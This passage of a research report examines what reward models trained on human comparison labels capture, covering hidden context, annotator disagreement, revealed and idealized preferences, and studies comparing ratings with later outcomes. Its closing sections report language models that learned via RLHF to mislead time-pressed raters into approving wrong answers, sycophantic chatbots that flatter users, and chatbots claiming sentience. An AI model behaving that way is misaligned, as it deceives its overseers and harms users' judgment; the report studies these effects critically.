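The width of a predicted distribution is also hard to interpret. These distributions have no fixed zero point, like ordinary reward scores. Fang and colleagues prove that they have no fixed scale either, since doubling every mean and standard deviation leaves all predicted choices unchanged. The zero point and the scale could both differ from prompt to prompt, which would change the variance shares above. The drop from 0.89 and 0.77 to 0.53 is therefore better treated as a warning of hidden context than as a measure of how much the data contain.

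Fang and colleagues fix the scale by adding two rough quality labels to each response, which record whether it clears a low bar and a high bar. The chances of clearing the two bars give two equations, which can be solved for the response's mean and standard deviation. For example, if the low bar is at 0 and the high bar is at 1, a response with an 84% chance of clearing the low bar and a 50% chance of clearing the high bar has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of about 1.

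In their experiments, a normal-distribution model without the extra labels performed about as well as an ordinary reward model. Trained on HelpSteer3, the two scored 78.7% and 79.4% on RewardBench, and a version with quality labels from the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 83.8%. With MultiPref, the same approach raised RewardBench accuracy from 71.7% to 80.4% but lowered accuracy on PPE's human votes from 59.3% to 58.2%. The quality labels may have trained the model to favor answers that DeepSeek rates highly, which would help more on RewardBench's clear cases than on individual votes.

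### Predicting one user's preferences

Another approach is to give the reward model the missing context, such as who is asking. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models can use this context. It has 2,830 questions from different users about art, lifestyle and society, each with about five points that the user wanted the answer to address. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response that covered these points and another that avoided them.

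Five annotators other than the users rated the responses from 1 to 5. On meeting the user's personal criteria, the chosen responses averaged 4.84 to 4.93, depending on the subject, and the rejected ones 1.44 to 1.49. The gap was much smaller on helpfulness, a measure of general quality, where the chosen responses averaged 4.89 to 4.97 and the rejected ones 4.30 to 4.55.

The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, chose correctly on 72.4% to 75.9% of pairs, depending on the subject. But in the main test, the models received no information about the user, so a score above 50% cannot show that a model had learned that user's tastes. Ma and colleagues attribute such scores to overlap between what individual users wanted and what people generally value, which fits the small gap in helpfulness. Gemini 3 Flash may also have had an advantage because it wrote the responses, although the researchers checked for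 stylistic clues that a model could exploit and report finding none.

Knowing the user's actual criteria made a large difference. A language model that received them agreed with the annotators' ratings on 97.5% of pairs. Inferring the criteria from the user's past questions was harder. Adding those questions directly to the prompt made reward models less accurate. Accuracy recovered, and often exceeded its original level, when the researchers trained a separate model to turn the questions into a list of likely criteria.

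Four methods for personalised reward modelling scored between 48.8% and 67.6%, below the best general models. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the benchmark has only one question per user, and some of these methods normally learn from several.

Ma and colleagues also report that their benchmark predicts how well a reward model works when developers use it to select responses or train a model. The rank correlations were 0.26 and 0.37, higher than for two older personalised test sets, but with only six reward models, chance could easily produce correlations of that size.

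### How annotators weigh competing principles

Even if we knew who the annotator was, we wouldn't know which considerations decided their choice. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, describe a user who feels tired and can't sleep. One response lists possible illnesses, another recommends seeing a doctor and a third offers reassurance. An annotator could choose any of them, depending on whether they put accuracy, referral to experts or calming the user first. The paper calls this freedom discretion, by analogy with the latitude judges have when legal principles conflict.

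To measure how often principles conflict, Buyl and colleagues took 21 of them, such as being helpful and rejecting cruelty, from an earlier project. GPT-4o judged which response in each pair better followed each principle, if either did. In two datasets of safety comparisons, the principles conflicted on 15% to 20% of pairs. On the rest, they either all favoured the same response or favoured neither.

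When the principles agreed on which response was better, annotators still chose the other one in 28.9% of pairs in the harmlessness portion of Anthropic's data and 14.4% in a second dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF. The paper calls these choices arbitrary. Some probably were, but others may reflect GPT-4o's mistakes or considerations the principles leave out, such as clear writing.

When principles conflicted, Anthropic's annotators most often favored rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty, though they did not favor any principle every time. Being helpful and protecting free speech ranked near the bottom. That order partly reflects the task, since this portion of the data was about avoiding harm.

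Reward models learned much of this weighting. Two reward models that the researchers trained on Anthropic's data ranked 14.3% and 20.5% of pairs of principles in the opposite order from the annotators. They went against agreed principles in about 22% of comparisons, less often than the annotators did, perhaps because a model fitted to many labels smooths out individual slips. A reward model that has learned this order of priorities can have high held-out accuracy, but that doesn't show that anyone chose or endorsed the order. It comes from all the annotators' labels pooled together, and individual annotators may have had quite different priorities.

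### Disagreement as information

The philosophers Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025) argue in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment* that developers lose knowledge when they merge such differences into one label. They use the term "perspectival homogenization" for suppressing relevant disagreement without justification while building an AI system. They argue that disagreement can matter even when a question isn't subjective, contrary to the common assumption that it is then noise to average away. Medical experts, for example, can disagree about clinical data in ways that reveal something about the case.

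They argue that disagreement can improve knowledge because people with different backgrounds bring different information and tend to make different mistakes. People who disagree also have a reason to look for evidence and examine each other's arguments. Annotators who work alone and submit only a choice don't get this second benefit, because it requires discussion.

Fazelpour and Fleisher draw on standpoint theory, a branch of feminist philosophy, to argue that people who have faced a form of oppression and thought critically about it with others may notice things that other people miss. When annotators label hate speech, a majority vote can therefore discard the judgments of those who understand it best. Fazelpour and Fleisher stress that members of a group don't automatically have this understanding, and that people outside the group can acquire it. Recruiting annotators by demographic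 category is thus only a rough way to find it.

Other things being equal, a developer who learns that annotators were sharply divided over a certain kind of post should also be less confident in a classifier trained on their labels. The same applies to a reward model trained on divided labels.

Fazelpour and Fleisher do not claim that all disagreement is valuable, and diversity may add little to routine tasks. Knowing who gave each label can help a developer tell useful disagreements from the rest. If 20% of annotators reject a painkiller dose that the other 80% accept, a record of their occupations could show whether the minority were nurses.

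## Why predicting stated comparisons cannot identify revealed or idealized preferences

If the annotators who rejected the painkiller dose turned out to be nurses, that would be a good reason to think the other 80% had missed something. But the reason comes from what we know about nurses, not from the comparisons. However many comparisons a developer collects, they don't establish which answer the annotators would follow for their own child, or which they would prefer if they understood the dose. The argument for this has three premises and a conclusion:

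1. Held-out accuracy depends only on the reward model's scores and the recorded labels.
2. A label records what someone said was better, which can differ from what they would choose for themselves and from what they would prefer if better informed.
3. The labels do not show how often they differ from those other preferences, or on which pairs.
4. Therefore the same accuracy is compatible with many different revealed and idealized preferences, and accuracy alone cannot establish which of them people have.

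Economists call this a failure of identification. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, describes identification as the question of whether data can distinguish the true model from others that would produce the same observations. Data that fail this test can still be evidence, so a failure of identification does not make accuracy uninformative.

The premise about what accuracy depends on follows from its definition, and it holds whoever or whatever supplied the labels.

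Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that annotators mostly give "goodness-of-a-kind" judgments, which assess how well a response meets a standard such as helpfulness. These judgments can differ from the annotator's own preferences, just as a teacher can mark one essay above another without wanting to read either again. In an example from the same paper, most users say they would enjoy a language model that writes out copyrighted short stories. The same users might oppose such a model once they considered the law and the effect on writers. Experiments are needed to show how often such differences occur. Even if labels always matched informed preferences, researchers would have to collect those preferences to find that out.

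### How far accuracy limits the match with a target

The premise that errors in the labels cannot be detected from the labels alone can be made exact. Suppose that a target, such as what annotators would prefer if informed, favours one response in every pair. Let a be the reward model's held-out accuracy, and let q be the share of pairs on which the label matches the target. The bound below was calculated for this report, not taken from the papers discussed here, and uses only the standard limits on how far two sets can overlap.

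Let x be the share of pairs on which the model matches the label and the label matches the target. Every pair then falls into one of four groups:

| | Label matches the target | Label does not match the target |
|---|---|---|
| Model matches the label | x (model is right) | a − x (model is wrong) |
| Model does not match the label | q − x (model is wrong) | 1 − a − q + x (model is right) |

The model is right in the bottom right cell because there are only two responses, so a model that rejects a wrong label must choose the right response. Adding the two cells in which the model is right gives a match with the target of 1 − a − q + 2x. The overlap x can't be larger than a or q, and it can't be smaller than 0 or a + q − 1. Putting these limits into the sum gives

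$$|a+q-1| \;\le\; \text{match with target} \;\le\; 1-|a-q|$$

If a reward model agrees with 75% of held-out labels and 80% of those labels match the target preference, the model matches the target on between 55% and 95% of pairs. It reaches 95% if it disagrees with every wrong label, which leaves only 5% of pairs where it disagrees with a correct one. It falls to 55% if it agrees with every wrong label, so that all its disagreements are with correct ones. If the model's prediction errors were independent of the label errors, it would match the target on 0.75 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 65% of pairs.

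A held-out test measures a, how often the reward model agrees with people's stated comparisons, but not q, how often those comparisons agree with their revealed or idealized preferences. If q is unknown, 75% accuracy is compatible with the model matching those preferences anywhere from 0% to 100% of the time, since q = 0.25 allows 0% and q = 0.75 allows 100%. Measuring how often annotators agree, or how often one annotator repeats an answer, does not determine q either, because people can share a mistake and make it every time.

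Held-out accuracy can also rank two reward models in the wrong order when the goal is to match annotators' informed judgment. Suppose annotators pick the longer answer against their own informed judgment on 30 of 100 pairs and follow that judgment on the other 70. A model that predicts every choice they make has 100% accuracy but matches their informed judgment on only 70 pairs. A model that always matches their informed judgment has 70% accuracy. A developer who compared the two on held-out labels would choose the first model, and further training on the same labels would push the second towards the annotators' mistakes.

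The same counting shows when a lead in accuracy is safe. If one model is more accurate than another, its lead in matching the target equals its lead in accuracy minus twice the extra share of wrong labels it reproduces. That extra share can't exceed 1 − q. The more accurate model is therefore certain to match the target better only if

$$\text{lead in accuracy} > 2(1-q)$$

With q at 0.80, the lead would have to exceed 40 points to guarantee the ranking. In the coding comparisons from *DualEval*, one reward model led the other by 16.6 points. That lead guarantees the same ranking on a target other than the recorded votes only if fewer than 8.3% of the votes differ from the target. If more differ, the ranking may well still be right.

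### Many goals fit the same behaviour

Developers can't avoid the problem just by watching what people do instead of asking them. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that behaviour alone isn't enough to infer a person's preferences, even for an observer who can already predict everything that person will do.

A person can be modelled as a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and so contains all of the person's skill, bias and error. An observer sees only the actions. For any reward function, some planner would produce those same actions, so the actions alone cannot rule out any reward function.

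The proof concerns sequences of actions, but the idea also applies to labelling. The four invented annotators below always mark the longer answer as better.

| What the annotator wants | How the annotator gets from the want to a label |
|---|---|
| Longer answers | Picks what they want |
| Accurate answers | Takes length as a sign of accuracy |
| Shorter answers | Always picks the opposite of what they want |
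| Nothing in particular | Picks the longer answer out of habit |

A reward model that gives longer answers higher scores would predict all four perfectly.

Scientists who face many explanations for the same data usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann tested whether it helps here. They measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. Any explanation of a person's behaviour must contain enough information to generate that behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself. Three absurd explanations come close to this minimum, because each adds only a few lines to that program:

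- The person wants nothing and would act this way regardless.
- The person wants to do exactly what they are doing at each moment, and always succeeds.
- The person wants to avoid exactly what they are doing at each moment, and always fails.

A sensible explanation of a person's choices has an opposite that predicts the same choices and is about equally simple. The opposite explanation reverses all the person's goals and gives them a planner that reverses the goals again before acting. We therefore can't use simplicity to tell whether someone wants safe answers and usually recognises them, or wants dangerous answers and usually fails to pick them.

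These results assume a programming language in which operations such as reversing a sign are short. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, and support by argument, that a sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones. A realistic account of human error needs a lot of detail. For instance, it would have to explain why seeing an irrelevant number beforehand seems to change what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about what counts as an error.

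The Boltzmann model of choice contains the same ambiguity. Reversing the sign of both β, its measure of the chooser's reliability, and every utility leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Developers assume that β is positive, which means that annotators tend to choose what they think is better. This is surely right for most people, but the labels don't establish it.

Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, because they concern what counts as approximately rational behaviour and which goals are likely. They don't conclude that inferring preferences is hopeless. People often agree when they judge each other's goals and mistakes, so they must share assumptions beyond simplicity.

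Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose an assumption that may be strong enough. Under "resource rationality", people make sensible use of limited time and attention, so many apparent errors are reasonable shortcuts. An observer who accepted this would give more weight to a choice made after long thought, and would think it more likely that a hurried annotator takes length as a sign of accuracy than that the annotator always picks the opposite of what they want. This is a promising way to interpret labels, but the assumption comes from outside the data, which supports Armstrong and Mindermann's main point. Applying it would also require information that training records usually omit, such as how long the annotator spent.

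### Revealed preference as a target

The case for revealed preference is that anyone can observe choices, and people who bear the consequences of a choice have a reason to get it right. In 1938, the economist Paul Samuelson set out to remove utility from economics because economists widely believed they could not measure it. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) recounts how the programme developed. In 1950, Hendrik Houthakker showed that restrictions on observable choice could yield the same predictions about demand as a theory of preferences. In 1967, Sydney Afriat showed how to construct a utility function from a finite set of choices.

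Beck separates this programme from the claim that preferences in economics are just patterns in choice. Anyone who accepts that claim can set Armstrong and Mindermann's puzzle aside, because there is no hidden goal behind the behaviour that an observer could get wrong. On that view, a reward model that predicted people's choices would have fully captured their preferences.

To identify revealed preferences, a reward model would have to predict the relevant choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preferences notes that we can treat people's answers to questions as another kind of choice behaviour, so an annotator's click would count as a choice. But the annotator is choosing how to complete a paid task, and the click may show how they understood the job. It doesn't show which answer about painkillers a parent would act on.

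The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen has criticised revealed preference theory since the 1970s. In *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973), he argued that economists find the theory's axioms plausible because they already think of choices as expressing preferences, and that people can follow a social rule even when it goes against their own ranking. In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), he argued more generally that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's aims or values.

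The encyclopedia entry gives the example of a polite dinner guest who declines the last apple in the bowl but would take it if there were also an orange. These choices violate a basic axiom of revealed preference theory, under which adding an orange should not make the guest switch from nothing to the apple. They still make sense, because it is rude to take the last piece of fruit.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman objects that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. Beck illustrates this with the philosopher Johanna Thoma's example of Sam, who eats a spoonful of wasabi believing it is avocado. Anyone who concluded that Sam likes wasabi would predict Sam's next meal badly. Hausman (2023) adds in *Subjective total comparative evaluations* that people have preferences between outcomes they can't choose, such as which move an opponent makes in a game. Also, if preferences were just choices,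 citing a preference for a choice would not explain it.

Hausman holds that a preference in economics is an overall ranking that accounts for everything the person considers relevant to the choice. By that standard, an annotator who follows instructions to judge helpfulness reports only part of a preference.

Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, replies that the objection about beliefs requires only a small concession. Economists need to know how a person understood the options, but once they describe the options that way, they can still treat preferences as patterns in choice. On this account, Sam chose what looked like avocado. According to Beck, Thoma sees several benefits in leaving the psychology out, including that the theory applies however people reach their decisions. Beck answers that economists can get the same benefits by treating preferences as mental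 states defined by their causes and effects.

Economists may not need to settle this dispute, but the concession matters for reward models. An annotator who unknowingly picks the answer with the overdose has, in Thoma's terms, chosen what looked like a safe dose, so the choice is evidence of a preference for safety. But the reward model receives only the text, in which the chosen answer recommends an overdose. To recover the preference, a developer would need to know what the annotator believed, and could not learn that from the label or from a choice made at home.

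Gabriel adds objections that would apply even if we could infer preferences from choices without error. People choose things that harm them, through ignorance, addiction or impatience. Some want others to suffer, or want to control how others live. People who have had few opportunities may have learned to want less than they are entitled to. And everyday choices provide little information about emergencies and other rare situations, where a mistake could matter most. People's choices may still be relevant, but for these reasons a reward model could predict them perfectly and be a poor guide to how an assistant should behave.

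### Idealized preference as a target

Idealized preference handles the overdose case, because an annotator who knew the facts would choose the safe dose. Several philosophers and economists have defended versions of this idea. John Harsanyi defined a person's true preferences as the ones they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest care and were in a suitable state of mind. Richard Brandt held that a desire is rational if it would survive repeated and vivid exposure to the relevant information. Peter Railton asked what a fully informed version of a person would want their actual self to want. The informed version may want something different for themselves, since someone who knew every street would not need a map but would want their uninformed self to carry one.

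David Sobel objected that no single person could possess all the information such accounts require. Knowing what a way of life is like may require living it, and some lives would feel different to anyone who remembered the alternatives. Connie Rosati argued that taking in so much information could change a person's character, so it is unclear why the actual person should accept the judgment of the informed version. These objections are most serious for choices between whole ways of living. A parent choosing between two answers about painkillers needs only a fact or two, and learning them will not change the parent's character.

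In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) criticise economists who treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to work out what the person would have chosen without those mistakes. In one experiment they discuss, students who could choose between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who had been given the mug and could sell it back valued it at $7.12. The two groups faced the same outcomes, so the difference seems irrational, but it does not show whether the higher figure is too high or the lower one too low.

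In another of their examples, workers chose a free snack to be delivered a week later. They were more likely to pick something unhealthy if they chose in the late afternoon, when most were probably hungrier. The time of day is a poor reason to choose a different snack for next week, but knowing this doesn't settle whether an apple or a chocolate bar is the right choice.

Infante and colleagues argue that economists who search for purified preferences picture a person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. These economists attribute errors to the shell and assume the inner agent is rational, without explaining the psychology of how it reasons.

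Preference data raise the same problem. Even if the two wordings of the reactor request in PluriHarms asked for the same thing, removing the effect of wording from their harm ratings would require knowing which wording, if either, produced the right rating.

Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, argues that purification can do without an inner agent if it relies on structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, instead of on how the person reasons. That answers the complaint about psychology. But attitudes can often be made to fit together in more than one way, as the Allais paradox shows. Many people make both of these choices:

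- They prefer a certain $500,000 to a gamble with a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing.
- They prefer a 10% chance of $2,500,000 to an 11% chance of $500,000.

Removing an 89% chance of $500,000 from both options in the first pair gives the second pair, so expected utility theory requires people to prefer the corresponding option in each. They could restore consistency by changing either choice, and the theory doesn't determine which.

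An idealized preference may therefore have no definite content in some cases, probably including comparisons of tone or style. The bound above assumes that the target favours one response in every pair, so q is undefined where it favours neither.

Infante and colleagues accept that some true preferences are uncontroversial. When energy companies sell exactly the same product under different tariffs, it is reasonable to assume that customers want to pay less and that anyone who picks a more expensive tariff has made a mistake. Tariffs can be ranked objectively by price, but mugs and snacks have no such ranking. Judging whether code runs or a dose is safe is similar to comparing tariffs, because facts independent of the annotator's taste settle most of the question.

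Gabriel also points out that someone who knows the facts and chooses effective means can still want almost anything, including harm to themselves or others. To exclude such wants, a developer has to apply some standard beyond information and logic. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) makes a similar point about "laundered" preferences, from which economists have removed the effects of bias or addiction. Deciding what to remove requires a view of what is good for people, which a ranking of preferences doesn't contain.

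Preferences can also change without becoming better informed. Someone may take up a religion or lose old interests, and rationality alone doesn't determine whether an assistant should serve their earlier or later preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider this the main limitation of using informed preferences as a target.

### Norms in place of preferences

Their alternative is to stop treating preferences as the target. They argue that preferences come from people's reasons and values, so a list of preferences is a poor guide to new cases. Two annotators may both choose the shorter of two answers, one because it is clear and the other because it avoids a sensitive topic. The two annotators would disagree about a short answer that addressed the sensitive topic directly.

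Some preferences may also be incomplete. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine someone choosing between a democracy where they risk severe poverty and a country with material security but no political freedom. The person may be unable to rank the two and still not think them equally good. An annotator who had to choose A or B would produce a ranking anyway, and a reward model would learn from it.

They propose that an AI system should follow norms that suit its role, and that the people it affects should negotiate and agree on those norms. A good general-purpose assistant would be open about not knowing exactly what someone wants. It would help the person make hard choices without pretending that one option was best. It would let the person's values change without manipulating them, and might refuse to help them harm others. It would still need to learn each user's preferences, but its standard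 of success would be how well it assisted them.

This view is more favourable to comparison labels. If annotators are already judging whether responses are helpful, harmless and truthful, their labels are fairly direct evidence about those standards. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) follows Zhi-Xuan and colleagues in describing RLHF as training on norms for a particular context rather than on users' preferences. This fits the procedure well, since annotators work from written criteria and are rarely the people who asked the questions.

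Even so, high accuracy doesn't show that the annotators applied the norms correctly. If "helpful" includes giving a safe dose, the annotators who missed the overdose misapplied the standard, and the bound holds with the correct verdict as its target. High accuracy also doesn't show that the norms suit the role or that anyone affected agreed to them.

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) criticizes current training methods for treating preferences as uniform and fixed. According to *Constructive Alignment* (2026), people partly form their preferences while using AI systems, so satisfying their expressed preferences doesn't show whether a system respects users or has taught them to want what it provides. If an assistant's flattery gradually led people to prefer flattering answers, a reward model trained on their new comparisons could be just as accurate as one trained on their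 old ones.

*Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) goes further and rejects aggregated human preferences as a target. It proposes that AI systems aim for competence within the limits of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and adapt to differing values only within those limits. But people also disagree about how to apply these standards. Using preferences at least gives some weight to what users want, and a developer who replaces preferences with norms may impose its own. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues try to prevent this by requiring agreement among those affected, but agreement is far harder to obtain than a set of labels.

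### When comparisons are good evidence

Comparison labels can be useful even when they don't identify the target preference. If nearly all labels match the target, a reward model with high accuracy must also match it on most pairs. For example, if 98% of labels match the target and a model has 95% accuracy, the model must match the target on between 93% and 97% of pairs. The width of this range is twice the smaller of the two error rates, as long as the accuracy and the share of matching labels add up to more than 100%. The accuracy lead needed to guarantee that one model matches the target better than another also shrinks, from 40 points when 80% of labels match the target to 4 points when 98% do.

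Such high rates are plausible for clear tasks. If one response answers the question and the other is off topic, what people say they prefer, what they would choose and what they would prefer on reflection will nearly always be the same. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves accept learned rewards for limited systems in narrow settings where people readily trade one value against another, such as planning a trip or helping with mathematics homework. For tasks like these, there is usually little reason to ask whether the annotators' stated preferences are their true ones.

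The defence depends on q being high for the comparisons that matter. Suppose a test set has 1,000 pairs, 20 of them about drug doses, and annotators choose the wrong response on all 20 and the right one on the rest. A reward model that reproduces every label then matches the informed judgment on 98% of pairs but is wrong on every dose question. A developer who wants to rely on a high q therefore needs to estimate it for each kind of question, using something other than the original labels.

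That estimate will require human judgment too. Someone has to decide what information would make a preference informed, interpret what a person was trying to do when they made a choice, or settle whether a response meets a norm. Developers would still need such judgments if they abandoned comparisons, so the fact that comparisons record opinions is not an objection to using them. If pharmacists rechecked the 20 dose questions, their verdicts would also be stated judgments, but they would be better evidence of what an informed parent would want because pharmacists know which doses are safe and can take the time to check.

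## Studies that compare ratings with later choices and better-informed judgments

Several studies have checked people's immediate ratings against what people later did, or against judgments made with more time or more facts.

### Tweets people engage with and tweets they want

Social media companies rank posts by predicting what users will do. In April 2023, Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or lingering on it for two minutes. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared the tweets the algorithm selected with what users said they wanted. They recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States and collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person, along with the ten most recent from accounts that person followed. Participants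 said whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one.

Twitter users rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher overall than those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological feed's political tweets. Twitter's own randomised tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm's feed. Time spent and stated preference therefore seem to differ slightly on politics. However, the figures on time came from other users and covered the whole feed, so they don't show that anyone spent longer on tweets they said they didn't want.

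Ranking by stated preference also had problems. When Milli and colleagues reordered each reader's feed by that reader's ratings of the tweets, the feed became less angry and less partisan, mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards opponents stayed about the same.

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) presents a mathematical model of a company that wants to make its users better off but observes only their behaviour. Engagement can mislead the company because users sometimes choose things in the moment that they don't want on reflection. In the model, users can spend long sessions on a site and get very little from them, and a series of changes can raise engagement steadily until users suddenly quit. Whether more engagement is good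 for users depends on what caused it. For instance, a news site could keep readers longer by publishing better articles or by making its articles harder to stop reading.

All this is indirect evidence about reward models. Twitter users scroll through posts that an algorithm has picked, while chatbot users ask for something and judge the reply. The theoretical model shows what could happen but doesn't estimate how often it does.

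### Chatbot ratings and continued use

compar:IA is a French government website where visitors put a prompt to two unnamed chatbots and vote for the better answer. From March 2026, when a visitor entered a prompt that a chatbot had already answered, the site drew lots. It either generated a new answer, which appeared on screen as the chatbot wrote it, or showed the stored answer all at once. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, found 265 texts that visitors had seen both ways. The same text won 57% of its decisive votes when it unfolded on screen and 29% when it appeared at once. Voters also called it superficial or incorrect more often when it appeared at once.

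For a reward model trained on these votes, the manner of delivery would be hidden context, so both versions would get the same score.

Chen and colleagues also studied delays caused by congestion at the companies running the chatbots. Across 324,029 conversations, slower answers gained no detectable advantage in the vote. But each doubling of the wait in the first exchange lowered the chance of a follow-up question by 1.3 percentage points, from a base of roughly 22%. Votes can't reflect a delay that affects both answers equally. The study measured how delay affected votes and follow-up questions from the same pool of visitors. It did not test whether people kept using the chatbots they had voted for.

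Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, examined how users' reactions on their first day with the Meta AI chatbot related to whether they were still active 8 to 14 days later. When the share of thumbs-up feedback was ten points higher, the odds of staying were 5% higher. The same increase in heart reactions was associated with 8% higher odds, and in thumbs-down feedback with 7% lower odds. If half of all users would have stayed anyway, 5% higher odds would raise that share to only 51.2%.

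Ratings and continued use are positively correlated here, but a rating only weakly predicts whether a particular person will return. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), a study of software developers using an AI tool, found a similarly weak correlation of 0.15 between the sentiment of a developer's prompts over four weeks and their return in the next four. Sentiment therefore accounts for about 2% of the variation in return. Neither study shows that a good experience made people return, because people who already like such tools may both praise them and keep using them.

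Reactions are easier to predict in aggregate. Han and colleagues trained a reward model to estimate the chance that a response would receive a heart. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average scores correlated at 0.95 with changes in real users' heart reactions. They warn that longer-term measures such as retention can be much harder to model.

Continued use is also a flawed measure of what people want. Someone may stop asking questions because the first answer was complete, or keep asking because it was confusing. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, conversations continued for more than twice as long on average as they did after other messages. They also tended to last longer after a chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. A developer who treated long conversations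 as proof of satisfaction would count these as successes.

Heart reactions are also flawed, because users often give them when a conversation is ending. In Han and colleagues' data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. So a disagreement between a rating and a later choice doesn't by itself show which is closer to what the person wants.

### Rating again after learning the outcome

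Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, asked people to rate a chatbot before and after they learned how its advice had turned out. They asked 200 online participants to shop for a product that met a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. Participants couldn't see the products' features, so they had to ask the chatbot. They decided whether to buy something and rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. The researchers then told buyers whether the product met the requirement, collected a second rating from everyone, and let buyers return what they had bought.

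Half the participants used a chatbot trained on feedback given straight after a conversation, and the other half used one trained on feedback given after a simulated outcome. In the utility column, a purchase scored −1 if the product failed the requirement and up to 1 if it met it, depending on how its price compared with the cheapest suitable option. Buying nothing scored 0.

| Feedback used in training | Rating before outcome | Rating after outcome | Regret rate | Average utility |
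|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% | −0.16 |
| After a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% | 0.43 |

In their immediate ratings, participants scored the two chatbots almost equally, with the one that led people to worse purchases very slightly ahead. After learning the outcome, they rated the other chatbot 1.06 points higher than that one. For the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, the immediate rating did not correlate significantly with how good the purchase was.

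Because the same people gave both ratings, differences between groups of raters can't explain the fall from 3.74 to 2.65. But the purchases were imaginary, the researchers assigned the requirements, and the chatbots' replies were written in advance. The training feedback also came from a language model standing in for people. The size of the fall may therefore be weak evidence about ordinary chatbot use, where many answers have no such clear outcome.

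A rating given after the outcome isn't always fairer, either. If an adviser honestly recommends a reliable car and it breaks down, the buyer may blame the adviser for bad luck. This is less of a concern in this experiment because the chatbots had the product details, so a false claim about resolution was the chatbot's own error.

Later reports can also support the first impression. In a trial described in *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026), 94 people who had talked to a chatbot about a breakup gave it an average of 7.92 out of 10 when asked if they would recommend it. A control group of 109 people, who had only completed surveys in an app, gave the app 5.80. Right after the session, 61.7% of the chatbot group and 19.3% of the control group reported a sudden insight. Among those who responded a week later, the figures were 55.7% and 22.8%. This suggests the favourable reaction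 lasted, but participants had received no new information that might have changed their minds.

### Approval of wrong answers

People may also rate an answer highly because they don't have time to find its mistakes. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave 35 people three minutes to check each answer to a question about a long passage, and gave ten students with programming experience ten minutes to check each program. They compared these verdicts with a more reliable answer key. For the passages, groups of three to five other readers had decided the right answers without a time limit. For the programs, the key was a set of tests, 34 per problem on average.

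Each rater judged work from language models before and after RLHF, without knowing which was which. After RLHF, raters approved 6.0 or 9.4 percentage points more of the answers about passages, depending on the reward model, and 14.3 points more of the programs, but correctness barely improved. Raters accepted 29.6% of the wrong programs before RLHF and 47.9% after. They earned more for correct verdicts and spent at least as much time on the work produced after RLHF, so carelessness probably doesn't explain the result.

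Before RLHF, the raters misjudged about 41% to 43% of the answers about passages, compared with the 50% expected from guessing between the two options. After RLHF with one of the reward models, they misjudged 58.5%. If 43% of comparison labels were wrong, then under the bound from the previous section, a reward model with 75% accuracy could be right on anywhere from 32% to 82% of pairs.

The experiment used tasks with definite answers and models with about 7 billion parameters, which are small and weak by current standards. Raters also judged what was correct instead of saying what they preferred. More recent studies have looked at personal advice, where there is usually no answer key.

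### Flattering answers

A chatbot is sycophantic when it flatters people or agrees with them too readily. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments, with 2,405 participants, on how people respond to sycophantic chatbots. In two, participants imagined a dispute in which an online community had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the community. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that was either sycophantic or not.

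Participants who received sycophantic replies rated them as better, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. They also felt more in the right and were less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In a 2025 preprint covering two of the experiments, Cheng and colleagues report that participants rated sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality. In the conversations about real conflicts, participants who received sycophantic replies were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship.

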